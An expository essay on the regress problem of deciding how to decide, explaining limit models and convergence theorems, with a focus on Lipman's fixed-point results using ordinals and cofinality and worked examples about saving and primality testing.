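# Limit models and convergence theorems as solutions to the regress problem in decision theory

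## The regress of deciding how to decide

Decision theory studies which option an agent should take, given what it wants and believes. Its standard models assume that finding the answer takes no time or effort. A bounded agent has limited time, memory and computing power, so it must also decide how long to think and by what method. These decisions also take thought. An agent that tried to make all of them before acting would have to decide how to decide, then decide how to do that, and so on without end. Philosophers and economists call this the regress problem. Some answer it with limit models and others with convergence theorems, two families of formal results about what happens as the hierarchy of decisions grows.

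### Building the hierarchy from one choice

Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, builds the hierarchy from the choice of how much money to save for retirement this year. In the base-level problem, D0, the options are sums of money, and a probabilistic model gives the effects of saving each sum. D0 does not represent deliberation about how much to save.

Instead of naming a figure at once, the saver can repeat last year's, work through a spreadsheet, or pay an adviser and follow the advice. Each of these is a decision procedure, a plan for which computation to run next, given past results, and when to stop and act. The problem D1 includes every option in D0, such as saving $6,000 immediately, and adds the decision procedures.

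She also has ways of choosing a procedure. She might try to remember which method worked well last time, or ask a colleague whether the adviser was worth the fee. Psychologists call thinking about one's own thinking metacognition. D2 adds these ways of choosing among procedures, D3 adds ways of choosing among those, and so on.

Each step fills a gap in the previous problem. D0 leaves out some of the things the saver could do, along with their costs. D1 corrects both omissions for procedures but leaves out the work of comparing them. D2 adds that work but does not include the work that D2 itself requires. As Mongin (2000) writes in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, "No programme automatically takes account of its own cost."

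In 1964 the economists William Baumol and Richard Quandt described an "optimally imperfect decision", which stops at D1. The agent refines its calculation until the cost of a little more equals the expected gain from it. Conlisk, in *Why Bounded Rationality?* (1996), a survey of the economic literature, objects that an agent unable to find the best option in the original problem has no obvious way of finding it in the enlarged one, which is often harder. He writes P for the original problem and F for the operation of adding the cost of deliberating, so the regress becomes the sequence P, F(P), F(F(P)) and so on.

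An invented example shows that an extra level can change which option is best. Suppose that the saver's best immediate guess leaves her, on average, $300 worse off than the ideal sum would. The spreadsheet would take a day, which she values at $200. She thinks it equally likely that the spreadsheet suits her circumstances and finds the ideal sum, for a total cost of $200, or that it suits them badly and still leaves her $220 worse off, for a total of $420. The average is $310, so guessing is the best option in D1, as it was in D0. In D2 she can also spend $30 worth of time finding out whether the spreadsheet suits her, then use it if it does and guess if it doesn't. Half the time this costs her $200 and half the time an average of $300, so with the $30 the total averages $280, which is less than the cost of guessing straight away. D0 and D1 agreed but D2 overturned them, so agreement between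 two neighbouring levels is no evidence that the hierarchy has settled, and a proof that it has must cover every level above.

The argument for going up a level applies only if the saver has a further way of thinking about her choice. If she has none, the next problem contains nothing new and the construction stops. Whether that happens, and how soon, is one of the main disagreements in the literature.

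### Savage's bet on a digit of pi

The statistician Leonard Savage met the same difficulty in the theory of probability. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply with the theory, she would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by making "allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would "entail paradox".

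Under expected utility theory, an agent should multiply the utility of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, add up the results, and take the option with the highest total. The probabilities attach to states of the world, where a state is a complete way that things might be, and the probability of a claim is the total probability of the states in which it is true. Suppose that the trillionth decimal digit of π is 7 (the argument is the same for any digit). Arithmetic does not vary from state to state, so the claim that the digit is 7 is true in every state and has probability 1, and the claim that it is any other digit has probability 0. A ticket that pays $10 if the digit is 7 is therefore worth $10. Most people have no idea which of the ten digits it is, so they would value the ticket at about $1, which seems sensible but violates the theory.

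The problem of the remote digit extends beyond π, and the philosopher Ian Hacking, in his reply to Savage, called it entirely general. If one claim logically implies another, the second is true in every state where the first is true, so an agent that obeys the theory can never be less confident of the second than of the first, however long the proof that connects them. The agent must in effect know all the implications of what it knows, an assumption the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka named logical omniscience. Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991) illustrates how strong this assumption is with a reader who knows the axioms of set theory and the rules of inference but does not thereby know all the theorems that follow from them.

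Economists have usually accepted the assumption as part of an idealisation. The agent of their textbooks, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes it, has complete information about its options, foresees their consequences perfectly, and is able to solve the optimization problem that results. No physical agent comes near this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports an example from Christopher Cherniak: a person with only 140 logically independent beliefs who wished to check them all for consistency would need to go through a number of cases 43 digits long, a job of some 20 billion years for a very fast supercomputer. (The entry calls the cases pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The huge number, 2 to the power 140, counts the ways of marking each belief true or false.)

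Savage's worry about paradox becomes clearer if we try the obvious repair of treating computation of the digit as an option with a price. If the computation costs $50 and the prize is $10, the agent should not compute. But the agent had to work out that conclusion too, and it may not know how long the computation would run or whether a cheaper method exists. If the repaired theory assumes that the agent sees at once which way of thinking is best, it still assumes omniscience about procedures, though no longer about digits. Hintikka's own remedy was to admit logically impossible states that the agent has not yet ruled out. Lipman builds his model on this remedy and treats computation as the process that rules those states out.

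In a 1954 remark that Conlisk quotes, Savage considered treating calculation as itself an act to decide on, but suspected that this would lead to "fruitless and endless regression". The economist Sidney Winter wrote in 1975 that an optimization covering all considerations, including its own costs, sounded as if it might run into the logical difficulties of self-reference. Two years later Leif Johansen concluded that at some point a decision has to rest on intuition. These were passing remarks, but in 1988 Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser tried to turn the complaint into a precise logical criticism of optimization. Lipman's 1991 paper gave a more favourable result, that under certain conditions the hierarchy does arrive at a problem in which the regress stops. Lipman found Mongin and Walliser's paper only after finishing his own, and noted that their approach and conclusions were quite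 different from his. When Conlisk surveyed the field in 1996, he could find only three papers that discussed the regress in any detail, which were Mongin and Walliser's, Lipman's, and one by the philosopher Holly Smith.

### Three questions about the hierarchy

An endless series is not in itself a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* compares two series with the same structure. Every natural number has a successor, and hardly anyone minds that there are infinitely many natural numbers. If every event is caused by an earlier one, there are infinitely many past events, which is much harder to accept because there is evidence that past time is finite. On this account, a regress is often objectionable because we have some independent reason to think there are only finitely many things of that kind. A bounded agent can surely perform only finitely many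 acts of thinking. So if the saver had to complete one act of deliberation for every level before putting any money away, she would never save. An endless hierarchy that merely describes her situation is less clearly a problem.

Thorstad asks three things of a solution to the regress problem, and each concerns a different question about the hierarchy.

One question is which decision problem the agent faces. The candidates include D0, D1, D2 and problems beyond every finite level. An agent can face a problem without having it in mind. A chess player with a forced win has the winning move as an option whether or not she has noticed it. Similarly, the claim that the saver faces D2 concerns what she could do, and Thorstad states explicitly that the hierarchy does not describe how agents must picture their situation.

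A fully described problem may still lack a rational solution, and Thorstad wants assurance that one exists, at least in typical cases. When there are finitely many options, each with a definite value, some option is always at least as good as the rest, but when there are infinitely many, there may be no such option. Suppose someone offers to pay a person as many dollars as the whole number she names. The offer is fully described, but whatever number she names, a larger one would have been better. A problem that combines infinitely many levels of deliberation could have the same defect, and a proof that such a problem exists does not rule this out.

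We still need to explain how a bounded agent could face a problem of the kind described. Thorstad observes that the effort needed to solve the problems rises rapidly with their level, while the benefit of adding another level soon dwindles. Problems at higher levels also bear less resemblance to anything a person arranging a pension faces. A theorist might prove that some very high-level problem exists and has a best option without explaining how a bounded agent could face it.

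Conlisk combines two separate doubts in a single sentence. He doubts that sequences such as P, F(P), F(F(P)) will often converge, and that the limit, if there is one, corresponds to any problem descriptive of a decision maker. A convergence theorem could remove the first doubt, but the second calls for an account of what it is to face a decision, which no such theorem supplies. Lipman says that his infinite sequence belongs to the theorist, who is trying to find the right model of the agent, and that the agent does not think its way through it. This answers the objection that nobody can think infinitely many thoughts, but it does not help an agent decide whether to think for another five minutes.

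Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) starts from the fact that people stop moving to higher-order problems at some finite point. For Lin, the regress problem is to explain what would make it rational to stop. One could explain this without knowing whether the hierarchy has a limit.

### Two families of answer

A limit model extends the hierarchy until one decision problem contains every option, including every way of deliberating, and the agent takes the best option in it. For the saver, this enormous problem would include "save $6,000 now", "use the spreadsheet", every method of choosing between such options, every method of choosing between those methods, and so on. The best option could still be very simple. In Lipman's model, the leading example, the agent takes the option that looks best to it, which may not actually be the best.

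A convergence theorem keeps the decision problems at different levels separate and identifies a level above which the rational options all lead to the same choice. Mongin uses a property called stationarity, which a hierarchy has if, from some level on, the recommendation at each level matches the one at the level below. He considers a regress of decisions harmless when it has this property. Gilbert Ryle had used a regress against an entire class of theories of intelligent action, and Mongin argues that Ryle was wrong to treat every infinite regress as a refutation.

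Convergence means different things in the two families. In a limit model the set of options stops growing, and in a convergence theorem the recommended choice stops changing. The choice can stop changing even if the set of options keeps growing. In the invented example, the saver's best plan in D2 was to spend $30 on finding out whether the spreadsheet suited her. Even if that knowledge were free, her average cost would be $250 instead of $280, so no cleverer way of obtaining it could save her more than $30. Suppose that every way of deliberating that first appears in D3 or higher costs at least $31. Then none of the options added at later levels is worth taking, and the plan from D2 remains best. If the set of options does stop growing, the choice also stops changing, barring ties, because all later problems are the same problem. But the set may not stop growing at any finite level.

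### Ordinals and fixed points

To speak of levels beyond all the finite ones, theorists number them with ordinals. An ordinal marks a position in an order that may run past all finite positions. The finite ordinals are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the first infinite one is omega, written ω. Rearranging the ordinary whole numbers is enough to produce it. Put all the even numbers first, in their usual order, and all the odd numbers after them:

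0, 2, 4, 6, … , 1, 3, 5, …

If we count positions from zero, 0 is at position 0, 2 is at position 1, and every even number has a finite position. The number 1 comes after all the even numbers, so its position is ω. The number 3 is at ω + 1, and 5 is at ω + 2. The numbers are the same as before, and a position can come after infinitely many others without anyone having to count to infinity.

The positions of 1 and 3 differ in a way that matters for the hierarchy. The number 3 comes directly after 1, so its position, ω + 1, is one step after ω. An ordinal reached by a single step like this is called a successor. Nothing comes directly before 1, because there is no last even number, so no single step reaches its position, ω. An ordinal above zero that no single step reaches is called a limit ordinal, and ω is the smallest. The next is ω + ω, the position that would follow all the odd numbers.

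The hierarchy of decision problems grows by two kinds of step. At a successor step, the theorist takes the problem at some level and adds the ways of deliberating about its options, which is how D1 came from D0. At a limit step, there is no immediately preceding problem to add to, so the theorist collects the options from all the levels below. Dω contains every option from the finite levels D0, D1, D2 and so on, and no others.

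A collection can leave out something that its members approach. If we collect the numbers that can be written with at most one decimal place, then those with at most two, then three, and so on, the result includes 3.1, 3.14, 3.141 and every longer truncation of π. π itself is missing because its decimals never end.

A fixed point is an object that an operation leaves unchanged. The operation "halve it and add one" turns 10 into 6 and 6 into 4, but 2 is a fixed point because it stays 2. In the regress problem, the object is a set of options, and the operation adds the ways of deliberating about them. A set is a fixed point if it already contains all the ways of deliberating about its options.

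Suppose a host has infinitely many acquaintances, numbered from 0, and guest 0 has accepted an invitation. Guest 1 will come only if guest 0 is on the list, guest 2 only if guest 1 is, and so on. One more acquaintance, Zoe, will come only if every numbered guest is on the list. In each round, the host adds everyone whose condition the current list meets. The first round adds guest 1, the second adds guest 2, and no finite round adds Zoe, because some numbered guest is always still missing. At the limit step, ω, the host combines all the earlier lists. The combined list includes every numbered guest. Zoe isn't on it, because she was on none of the earlier lists, but it meets her condition, so the next round, a successor step, adds her at ω + 1. The round after that adds nobody, so the list at ω + 1 is a fixed point. A host who examined only the finite rounds, or who stopped at ω, would have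 missed it. Similarly, a way of deliberating that draws on every finite level at once would be missing from Dω and would be added only at the next step.

Some operations have no fixed point. Georg Cantor proved that any set, finite or infinite, has more subsets than members. So if each round added a new guest for every possible selection from the current guest list, the list would grow at every ordinal. Whether the hierarchy of decision problems reaches a fixed point therefore depends on how many new ways of deliberating each level adds.

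A fixed point, where there is one, settles only which options there are. For example, the set of all whole numbers is a fixed point of the operation that adds each member's successor, because every successor is already in the set. If a person will receive as many dollars as the whole number she names, this set contains exactly her options, but none of them is best because she could always name a larger number.

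## Treating ways of deciding as options

Whether the hierarchy of decision problems ever stops growing depends on what counts as a way of deliberating. Lipman defines this precisely and illustrates the definition with a choice between two actions. Action 0 pays $100. Action 1 pays nothing if a particular 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it is composite (the product of two smaller whole numbers). The person choosing can see the number and knows what a prime is.

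Suppose the number is composite, though she hasn't worked this out. Action 1 is then the better choice, and a logically omniscient agent would take it immediately. Letting her choose a method of calculation does not by itself make the model more realistic. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes an agent that sees a number and then picks a computer program to report whether it is prime. If the number is composite, the best program prints "not prime" and halts without doing any arithmetic. An agent that could recognise this program as the best would already know that the number is composite. A useful model therefore has to represent how the options look to an agent that doesn't know this.

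### Limited rationality as imperfect perception

Lipman assumes that a bounded agent takes the option that looks best to it, as any other agent would, and that its limitation lies in how it perceives the options. A theorist could instead give the agent a special rule of choice, such as taking the first option that seems good enough. Lipman asks what could explain an agent's taking one action while perceiving another as the best available. He finds the same view in the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that people try to explain even a lunatic's behaviour by asking what seemed best to him.

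One might object that people sometimes do what they consider worse, out of habit or weakness of will. Lipman could reply that the worse option must have looked better at the moment of choice, but if that reply is always available, no behaviour could count against the rule. He also defends the rule on practical grounds, since nobody can hope to predict behaviour based purely on whim.

In Lipman's model, a perception consists of a set of states, S0, and a utility function, u0, which gives the value of each action in each state. For the 500-digit number, two states are enough for now, "prime" and "composite". If we measure utility in dollars, u0 gives action 0 the value 100 in both states, and gives action 1 the value 0 in "prime" and 200 in "composite". The base-level problem consists of S0, u0 and D0, the set containing only the actions.

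The state "prime" is logically impossible because the number is composite. The person still gives this state positive probability because she has not found the contradiction. She could find the contradiction by computing, and then eliminate the state.

Lipman took the idea of impossible states from Hintikka. *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (Jago 2006) sets out Hintikka's 1975 argument for them. If people considered only logically possible states, they would be logically omniscient, and they aren't. Jago's example is that mathematicians learned something from the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hintikka concluded that people also have to consider "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". He wanted the contradictions to be subtle enough for a competent logician to miss, but Lipman sets no such limit.

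Lipman credits the first discussion of this approach to Hacking's 1967 reply to Savage. Its central notion is personal possibility, which Pettigrew develops in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020). A state is personally possible for someone at a given time if nothing she has observed or worked out by then has ruled it out. Hacking used this notion against a standard argument for logical omniscience, that agents who lack it will accept bets that are certain to lose. Someone who thinks it 40% likely that the 500-digit number is prime will pay $3 for a ticket that pays $10 if it is. The number is composite, so she is certain to lose her $3. But she has not ruled out a state in which she wins, so she cannot tell from what she knows that the bet is bad. For Hacking and Pettigrew, her probabilities are at fault only if they commit her to bets that together lose money in every personally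 possible state.

This standard becomes stricter as a person reasons. Pettigrew imagines someone considering three sentences, A, B and C, where C means "A or B". Until she notices this, she has ruled out none of the eight combinations of true and false, and she is allowed to be more confident of A than of C. Once she notices, only four combinations remain, and being more confident of A than of C would expose her to a sure loss. Sinan Dogramaci objects that rules of this kind are vacuous, because for any claim, someone might not have ruled out that it is false. Pettigrew replies that each person must still respect what she has ruled out, so someone who has proved a formula but is only half confident of it breaks the rules.

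Impossible states remain controversial. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz considers a chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. How would we describe the impossible situation in which the move was safe? It can't be one in which the opponent's bishop is unable to reach the crucial square, because the player knows that it can. Schwarz concludes that the player has all the information but fails to put it together. Lipman's model can survive this objection because it uses states only to record how good the options look and what the computations might return, so it doesn't need a full description of a world in which the number is prime. But the model doesn't explain why a person overlooks a contradiction that follows from things she knows.

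Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, finds three difficulties with simply adding impossible states. First, it is unclear which ones to add, and whether to include a state in which 200 times 1 is not 200. Second, adding impossible states multiplies the options an agent has to compare. If a person can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits of the square root of 2, and thinks that each could be any numeral, the model needs at least 100,000 states where logic allows one, so each bet becomes a list of at least 100,000 payoffs. Third, the usual foundations of expected utility theory require sensible preferences given any information, but it is hard to say what someone should prefer on learning that envelope *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* holds $10 more than *c*, and *c* holds $10 more than *a*.

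His 1999 solution is to derive the impossible states from the agent's preferences. If she takes $100 instead of a box that must, by arithmetic, contain $200, the model includes a state in which the box is empty. The 1991 model instead takes the states and the utility function as given, so it does not predict from a description of a problem how that problem will look to someone.

### When computing is worth its cost

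Suppose the person offered the choice assigns "prime" a probability of 0.4. Action 0 is worth $100 to her. Action 1 pays $200 with probability 0.6, which is worth $120 on average. So she takes action 1 if she does not compute.

Suppose also that she has no computer but can pay a fee to have the number tested by hand, without error. After the test she would take action 0 if the number is prime and action 1 if it is composite, so her expected payoff, not counting the fee, is 0.4 × $100 + 0.6 × $200 = $160. This is $40 more than action 1 is worth, so the test is worth buying if the fee is less than $40. With a $30 fee, testing first is worth $130.

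The same reasoning applies to any probability *p* that the number is prime. If *p* is less than one half, she would otherwise take action 1, and the test helps her only if the number is prime, when she gets $100 instead of nothing. If *p* is more than one half, she would otherwise take action 0, and the test helps her only if the number is composite, when she gets $200 instead of $100. In either case the gain is $100, so computing first is worthwhile when

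cost < $100 × (the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*).

She should pay at most $50 for the test, and that much only when *p* is exactly one half. The limit falls towards zero as she becomes surer of either answer. About one 500-digit number in 1,150 is prime. If she knew this and believed that somebody had picked the number at random, the test would be worth less than nine cents to her.

Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, find the same pattern in a game that pays 10 for correctly stating whether a number is prime and 1 for passing. If the number is drawn at random from those below 2^40, always answering "not prime" earns close to 10, so a perfect method adds very little. Halpern and Pass put the value of learning a perfect method at close to 9 when primes and composites are equally likely, because an agent without one can do little better than pass.

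These calculations use expected utility, but Lipman's main result does not depend on it. He attaches probabilities to the states only in his formal appendix, where they help ensure that the limits of the construction are well defined. He wants to assume as little as possible about perceptions because they are "gut-level" views that the agent has before thinking, and they may lack the orderly structure of considered preferences.

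Lipman describes computations in general using a language, L, whose elements he calls words. L might contain every string of 0s and 1s, or every formula of a logical system. A computation is a function that assigns a word to each state. The full test assigns the word "prime" to the state in which the number is prime and "composite" to the state in which it is composite. Each state gets a different word, so the person learns from the result which state she is in.

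Other computations reveal less. Suppose we divide the state "composite" in two, according to whether the number has a factor below 100. A quick check by division returns "factor found" if it has one. It returns "nothing found" if the number is either prime or composite with only larger factors, so this answer leaves her with two states to consider.

A decision procedure is a tree that starts with either an action or a computation. If it starts with an action, the procedure is to take that action without computing, so D1 includes everything in D0. If it starts with a computation, the tree has a branch for each result the computation might return, and each branch leads either to an action, which ends the branch, or to another computation.

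One such tree begins with the quick check. If the check finds a factor, she takes action 1. If it finds nothing, she pays for the full test and acts on the result. Suppose the check costs $2, the full test costs $30, and she gives each kind of composite number a probability of 0.3. She then avoids the full test 30% of the time, which saves her $9 on average, or $7 after paying for the check. This tree is therefore worth $137 to her, compared with $130 for going straight to the full test.

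Lipman also allows trees in which some branches compute forever. He does so because no algorithm can determine, for every procedure, whether it will halt, so a theorist should not assume that the agent can tell.

### Doubt about the cost

So far, the person in the example has known exactly what the full test would cost, but in practice she might not. Lipman thinks such doubts explain why it seems wrong to assume that a bounded agent picks the best procedure. S0 covers her doubts about the actions and the results of computations, but it need not cover every doubt about procedures. Lipman therefore adds another state set, S1, for the additional doubts that D1 introduces. A complete state now consists of a member of S0 and a member of S1, and a new utility function, u1, gives the value of each option in D1 in each complete state.

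In a variant without the quick check, the full test will cost either $10 or $50, and she considers these equally likely whether or not the number is prime. The average cost is still $30, so testing first is still worth $130 and is the best option in D1. But if the test costs $50, she would do better to take action 1 without it, because the result is worth only $40 to her. A $3 trial run on a shorter number would show which cost to expect. The trial run is a computation about S1, so it first becomes available in D2. In the table, amounts are in dollars and the probability of each complete state is in brackets.

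| Option | Prime, test costs $10 (0.2) | Prime, test costs $50 (0.2) | Composite, test costs $10 (0.3) | Composite, test costs $50 (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Action 1 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 120 |
| Full test, then act on the result | 90 | 50 | 190 | 150 | 130 |
| Trial run, then full test only if it costs $10 | 87 | −3 | 187 | 197 | 132 |

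The trial run raises the average to $132, so the recommended option in D2 is one that D1 did not contain. She may also be unsure what the trial run will cost or whether it is a reliable guide. Those doubts require a further state set, S2. Computations about S2 then produce the new procedures in D3, and so on.

Halpern and Pass represent doubt about how much computation a decision takes, without adding levels. Their agent chooses the computer program with the highest expected utility, and each state specifies both whether a program's answer is right and how long the program takes. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), which applies the approach to games, they acknowledge that they assume agents understand how much computation each program takes. They also acknowledge that calculating the relevant probabilities may itself take a lot of computation. Lipman's higher levels are meant to include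 this further computation.

Lipman requires the perceptions at different levels to be consistent in one respect: adding options must leave the agent's perception of the old options unchanged. In symbols, for every action *d* in D0 and every complete state (s0, s1),

u1(*d*, (s0, s1)) = u0(*d*, s0).

In the table, action 1 is worth nothing in both columns where the number is prime and $200 in both where it is composite, whatever the test costs. The probabilities in Lipman's appendix satisfy a matching condition, which here means that the probabilities of the two columns for a prime number add up to 0.4, as before.

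The condition allows the person to change her mind when she computes. If the test returns "composite", for example, the value she places on action 1 rises from $120 to $200. The condition rules out a change that happens only because a theorist has written down a larger model. Lipman defends this by arguing that the theorist, not the agent, carries out the construction. Suppose she becomes suspicious of action 1 on hearing that someone is selling primality tests. If she knew about the tests all along, u0 should already have included her suspicion. If she has only just heard of them, she has received new information, which is different from a theorist adding a level.

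Lipman accepts that perceptions can depend on how someone presents a problem. In one of his examples, an agent has a list of 45,000 strategies, one of which is better than the first whatever happens. The agent will probably notice this if the better strategy is in row 2, but may well miss it if that strategy is in row 20,000.

### Limiting what one computation can reveal

We still need to specify which functions from states to words count as computations. Lipman shows that the hierarchy would have no fixed point under the natural choice, which is to count all of them.

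Given any two words in the language, say "yes" and "no", for every subset of the states there is a computation that returns "yes" in those states and "no" in all the others, so there are at least as many computations as subsets. With the two states "prime" and "composite", there are four subsets and four yes-or-no computations. One always returns "yes", one always returns "no", one returns "yes" only if the number is prime, and one returns "yes" only if it is composite. With ten states there would be 1,024. Each computation gives rise to at least one procedure, which runs it and then acts. Cantor proved that any set has more subsets than members, so there are more procedures than states, however many states the model contains. Lipman asks how the states could then capture all the uncertainty the agent might have about the procedures.

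A model can consistently have more procedures than states. The four states in the table record the values of four options, and they could also record the values of a thousand. The difficulty arises if the agent can be separately unsure about each procedure, for example about whether it takes little effort or a lot. A complete state has to settle all of these doubts, so three procedures require eight states, and in general the states must outnumber the procedures. But if every function counts as a computation, the procedures outnumber the states, so no model can meet both requirements. Lipman's construction makes a similar but weaker assumption. Whenever a level adds new procedures, the state set that comes with them has at least two members, so new procedures always bring some new uncertainty.

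Lipman avoids the difficulty by fixing a maximum number of state sets from which a single computation may use information. A computation uses information from S1, for example, if it can return different words in two complete states that differ only in their S1 part. The full test uses information from S0, and the trial run from S1. If the maximum were one, no single computation could reveal both whether the 500-digit number is prime and what the test costs, but a procedure could still find out both by running two computations in turn.

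The bound excludes nothing at level 1, where there is only one state set and every function from S0 to L still counts. Once there are more state sets than a single computation may use, the bound leaves some subsets of the complete states with no computation that picks them out, so the argument from subsets fails.

Lipman considers the restriction mild because the bound can be a very large infinite number. Any physical device produces its result after examining finitely many things, so an infinite bound wouldn't exclude anything a real agent could do. But such a loose bound also does little to make the modeled agent realistic. It doesn't limit time or memory, and it allows functions that no computer program could calculate, if they draw on few enough state sets. The limits of real agents enter the model only as costs in the utility functions, and Lipman leaves specifying those costs to complexity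 theory. Given the bound, he proves that the hierarchy has a fixed point, though not necessarily at a finite level.

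## The fixed point at which the hierarchy stops growing

The first candidate for a fixed point is Dω, which collects the options from all the finite levels. Lipman shows that it is usually not one, because some procedures draw on all the finite levels and so do not belong to any of them.

### Procedures that no finite level contains

The person with the 500-digit number can run computations about the number at level 1, about the costs of the level-1 procedures at level 2, and so on. Lipman describes a procedure that runs a computation from level 1, then one that first becomes available at level 2, then one from level 3, and so on without end. It never runs out of computations, because in his model new procedures always bring new uncertainty. D5 does not contain this procedure, because the procedure's sixth step uses a computation that first appears at level 6. Every other finite level lacks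 it for the same reason. Dω contains only what some finite level contains, so it lacks the procedure too. The procedure first appears one step later, in Dω+1.

A more sensible plan than thinking forever can have the same feature. Suppose that each computation returns either "enough" or "go on", and that the person acts as soon as she gets "enough". If the two answers are always equally likely, she runs two computations on average, and the chance that she runs more than 20 is less than one in a million. But D20 does not contain her plan, because the plan includes running a computation from level 21 after 20 answers of "go on".

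A theorist could exclude such plans by limiting how many computations a procedure may run. Lipman thinks this is appropriate if the agent has a deadline and every computation takes some minimum time. Otherwise he finds it artificial, since there is usually time for one more computation. The limit may also fail to exclude these plans. Suppose one computation estimates how many minutes the full test will take, and can return any positive whole number *k*. The agent then runs a computation from level *k* and acts. This procedure never runs more than two computations, but no finite level contains it, because *k* has no upper bound.

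A single computation can cause the same problem if it may use information from infinitely many state sets (S0, S1, S2 and so on), because such a computation is not available at any finite level.

Adding the missing procedures does not complete Lipman's hierarchy, although the host's guest list in the earlier example was complete at ω + 1. The procedures added in Dω+1 create new uncertainty, which makes new computations available in Dω+2, and so on. At the next limit ordinal, ω + ω, the hierarchy again lacks a procedure that runs one computation from each of the levels ω + 2, ω + 3, ω + 4 and so on.

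### How far the hierarchy has to go

To find where the hierarchy does stop, Lipman uses cofinality. The cofinality of a limit ordinal is the length of the shortest sequence of lower ordinals that eventually passes every lower ordinal. No finite sequence of whole numbers passes every whole number, but the sequence 0, 1, 2, … does, so the cofinality of ω is ω. The larger ordinal ω + ω also has cofinality ω, because the sequence ω + 1, ω + 2, ω + 3, … eventually passes every ordinal below ω + ω.

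The first ordinal with a larger cofinality is ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal. A collection is countable if we can label its members with different whole numbers. Every ordinal mentioned so far has only countably many positions below it, and ω₁ comes after all ordinals of this kind. In any countable sequence of positions below ω₁, each position has only countably many below it. Countably many countable collections together make only a countable collection, so the sequence passes only countably many positions. Uncountably many positions lie below ω₁, so some come after every position in the sequence. The cofinality of ω₁ is therefore ω₁ itself.

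The theorems also involve counting histories, which are records of the computations run so far and their results, such as "quick check: nothing found". Let ξ be the maximum number of state sets that one computation may use information from, and let |L| be the number of words in the language.

**Theorem 1.** Suppose α is a limit ordinal and new procedures keep appearing at the levels below it. Then Dα is a fixed point if and only if the cofinality of α is greater than both ξ and the number of histories of any procedure that uses computations about the uncertainty below α.

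**Theorem 2.** No procedure has more than 1 + |L| + |L|² + |L|³ + … histories.

**Corollary.** Some limit ordinal α is a fixed point.

Theorem 2 follows from counting branches. The first computation can return at most |L| different words. If another computation follows each of them, there are at most |L|² histories of length two, and so on. The corollary follows because, for any given size, there are ordinals with a greater cofinality, so one of them must exceed both ξ and the total in Theorem 2.

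The argument for Theorem 1 begins with the levels from which a procedure takes its computations. There are no more of these levels than the procedure has histories. If there are fewer of these levels than the cofinality of α, some position below α is above them all, and the procedure already exists there. The same reasoning applies to the state sets that one computation uses, so every computation also exists somewhere below α, and there is nothing left to add. If a procedure has at least as many histories as the cofinality of α, we can have it run computations from levels that have no upper bound below α, and Dα does not contain the resulting procedure.

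How far the hierarchy extends depends on the language and on ξ. Suppose that the language has two words, that ξ is finite, and that no branch of a procedure contains more than ten computations. The tree then contains at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 computations. Each comes from a finite level, so the problem at the highest of these levels contains the procedure, and the hierarchy stops at ω. The same is true of any finite language, even if the limit on branch length differs from one procedure to another. The limit can also be replaced by the weaker condition that every branch ends, because by Kőnig's lemma a tree with finitely many branches at each fork and no endless branch is finite. The plan that waits for "enough" fails this condition because the branch on which every answer is "go on" never ends, although its probability is zero.

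Now suppose that the language is countable, like all English sentences or all strings of 0s and 1s, that procedures may run forever, and that one computation may use countably many state sets. The total in Theorem 2 is then countable, so the cofinality of ω₁ exceeds it and the hierarchy stops at ω₁. It cannot stop sooner, because every limit ordinal below ω₁ has cofinality ω, and a procedure that runs forever has at least that many histories. The hierarchy therefore grows until ω₁ even for the two-word language if procedures may run forever.

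With a larger language, ω₁ may not be enough. Suppose the language has a word for every real number, as it would if an ideal instrument could report exact lengths. There are at least as many real numbers as positions below ω₁. If the state sets are rich enough, one computation can have that many results, and a procedure can follow them with computations whose levels together pass every position below ω₁. The first ordinal with more positions below it than there are real numbers is enough, provided ξ is no larger than the number of real numbers.

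Lipman also considers dropping ξ and requiring only that the state sets a computation uses form a set. In that case, no ordinal is in general a fixed point. The collection of options from all the ordinals together still has the fixed-point property, but it may be too large to be a set.

### From the options to a choice

An agent with no doubts about its options, or no means of reducing them, would reach a fixed point immediately. Lipman's result also covers agents that have both doubts and ways of reducing them. His argument from the fixed point to a choice has three premises:

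1. There is a decision problem whose states represent all the agent's uncertainty about its options, and whose options include every way the agent has of reducing that uncertainty.
2. The agent's limitations lie entirely in how it perceives its options, and this problem describes that perception completely.
3. An agent takes the option that it perceives as the best one available.
4. Therefore, the agent takes the option in this problem that it perceives as best.

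The argument is a reply to the objection that an agent unable to find the best action can't be expected to find the best procedure either. Suppose the person suspects that she should do a trial run before deciding whether to test the number. "Do the trial run first" is already among her options, and her suspicion is already reflected in how good that option looks to her, so she has no further decision to make about whether to think more. An economist can therefore assume that a bounded agent uses the "optimal" procedure and still account for the agent's limitations, because "optimal" means best in the agent's own view, which may be mistaken.

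According to Thorstad, theorists use limit models to claim that rational agents should take the optimal option. Lipman's conclusion, however, is about what an agent will do, and he allows the agent's perceptions to be "totally inaccurate". If the person badly misjudges the cost of the test, his argument implies that she will act on her misjudgement. To conclude that this is rational, we would need another premise about which perceptions are reasonable.

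The corollary supports the first premise only in part. It proves that the options stop growing, whatever sequence of state sets the theorist starts from, but not that those state sets match anyone's actual doubts. It is also non-constructive: it proves that suitable options, states and utilities exist but gives no method for finding them. An economist who wants to predict whether the person will pay for the test still has to discover how likely she thinks the number is to be prime and what she expects the test to cost. Lipman calls the step from the facts of a problem to the agent's perception of it important and difficult, and his model leaves it open.

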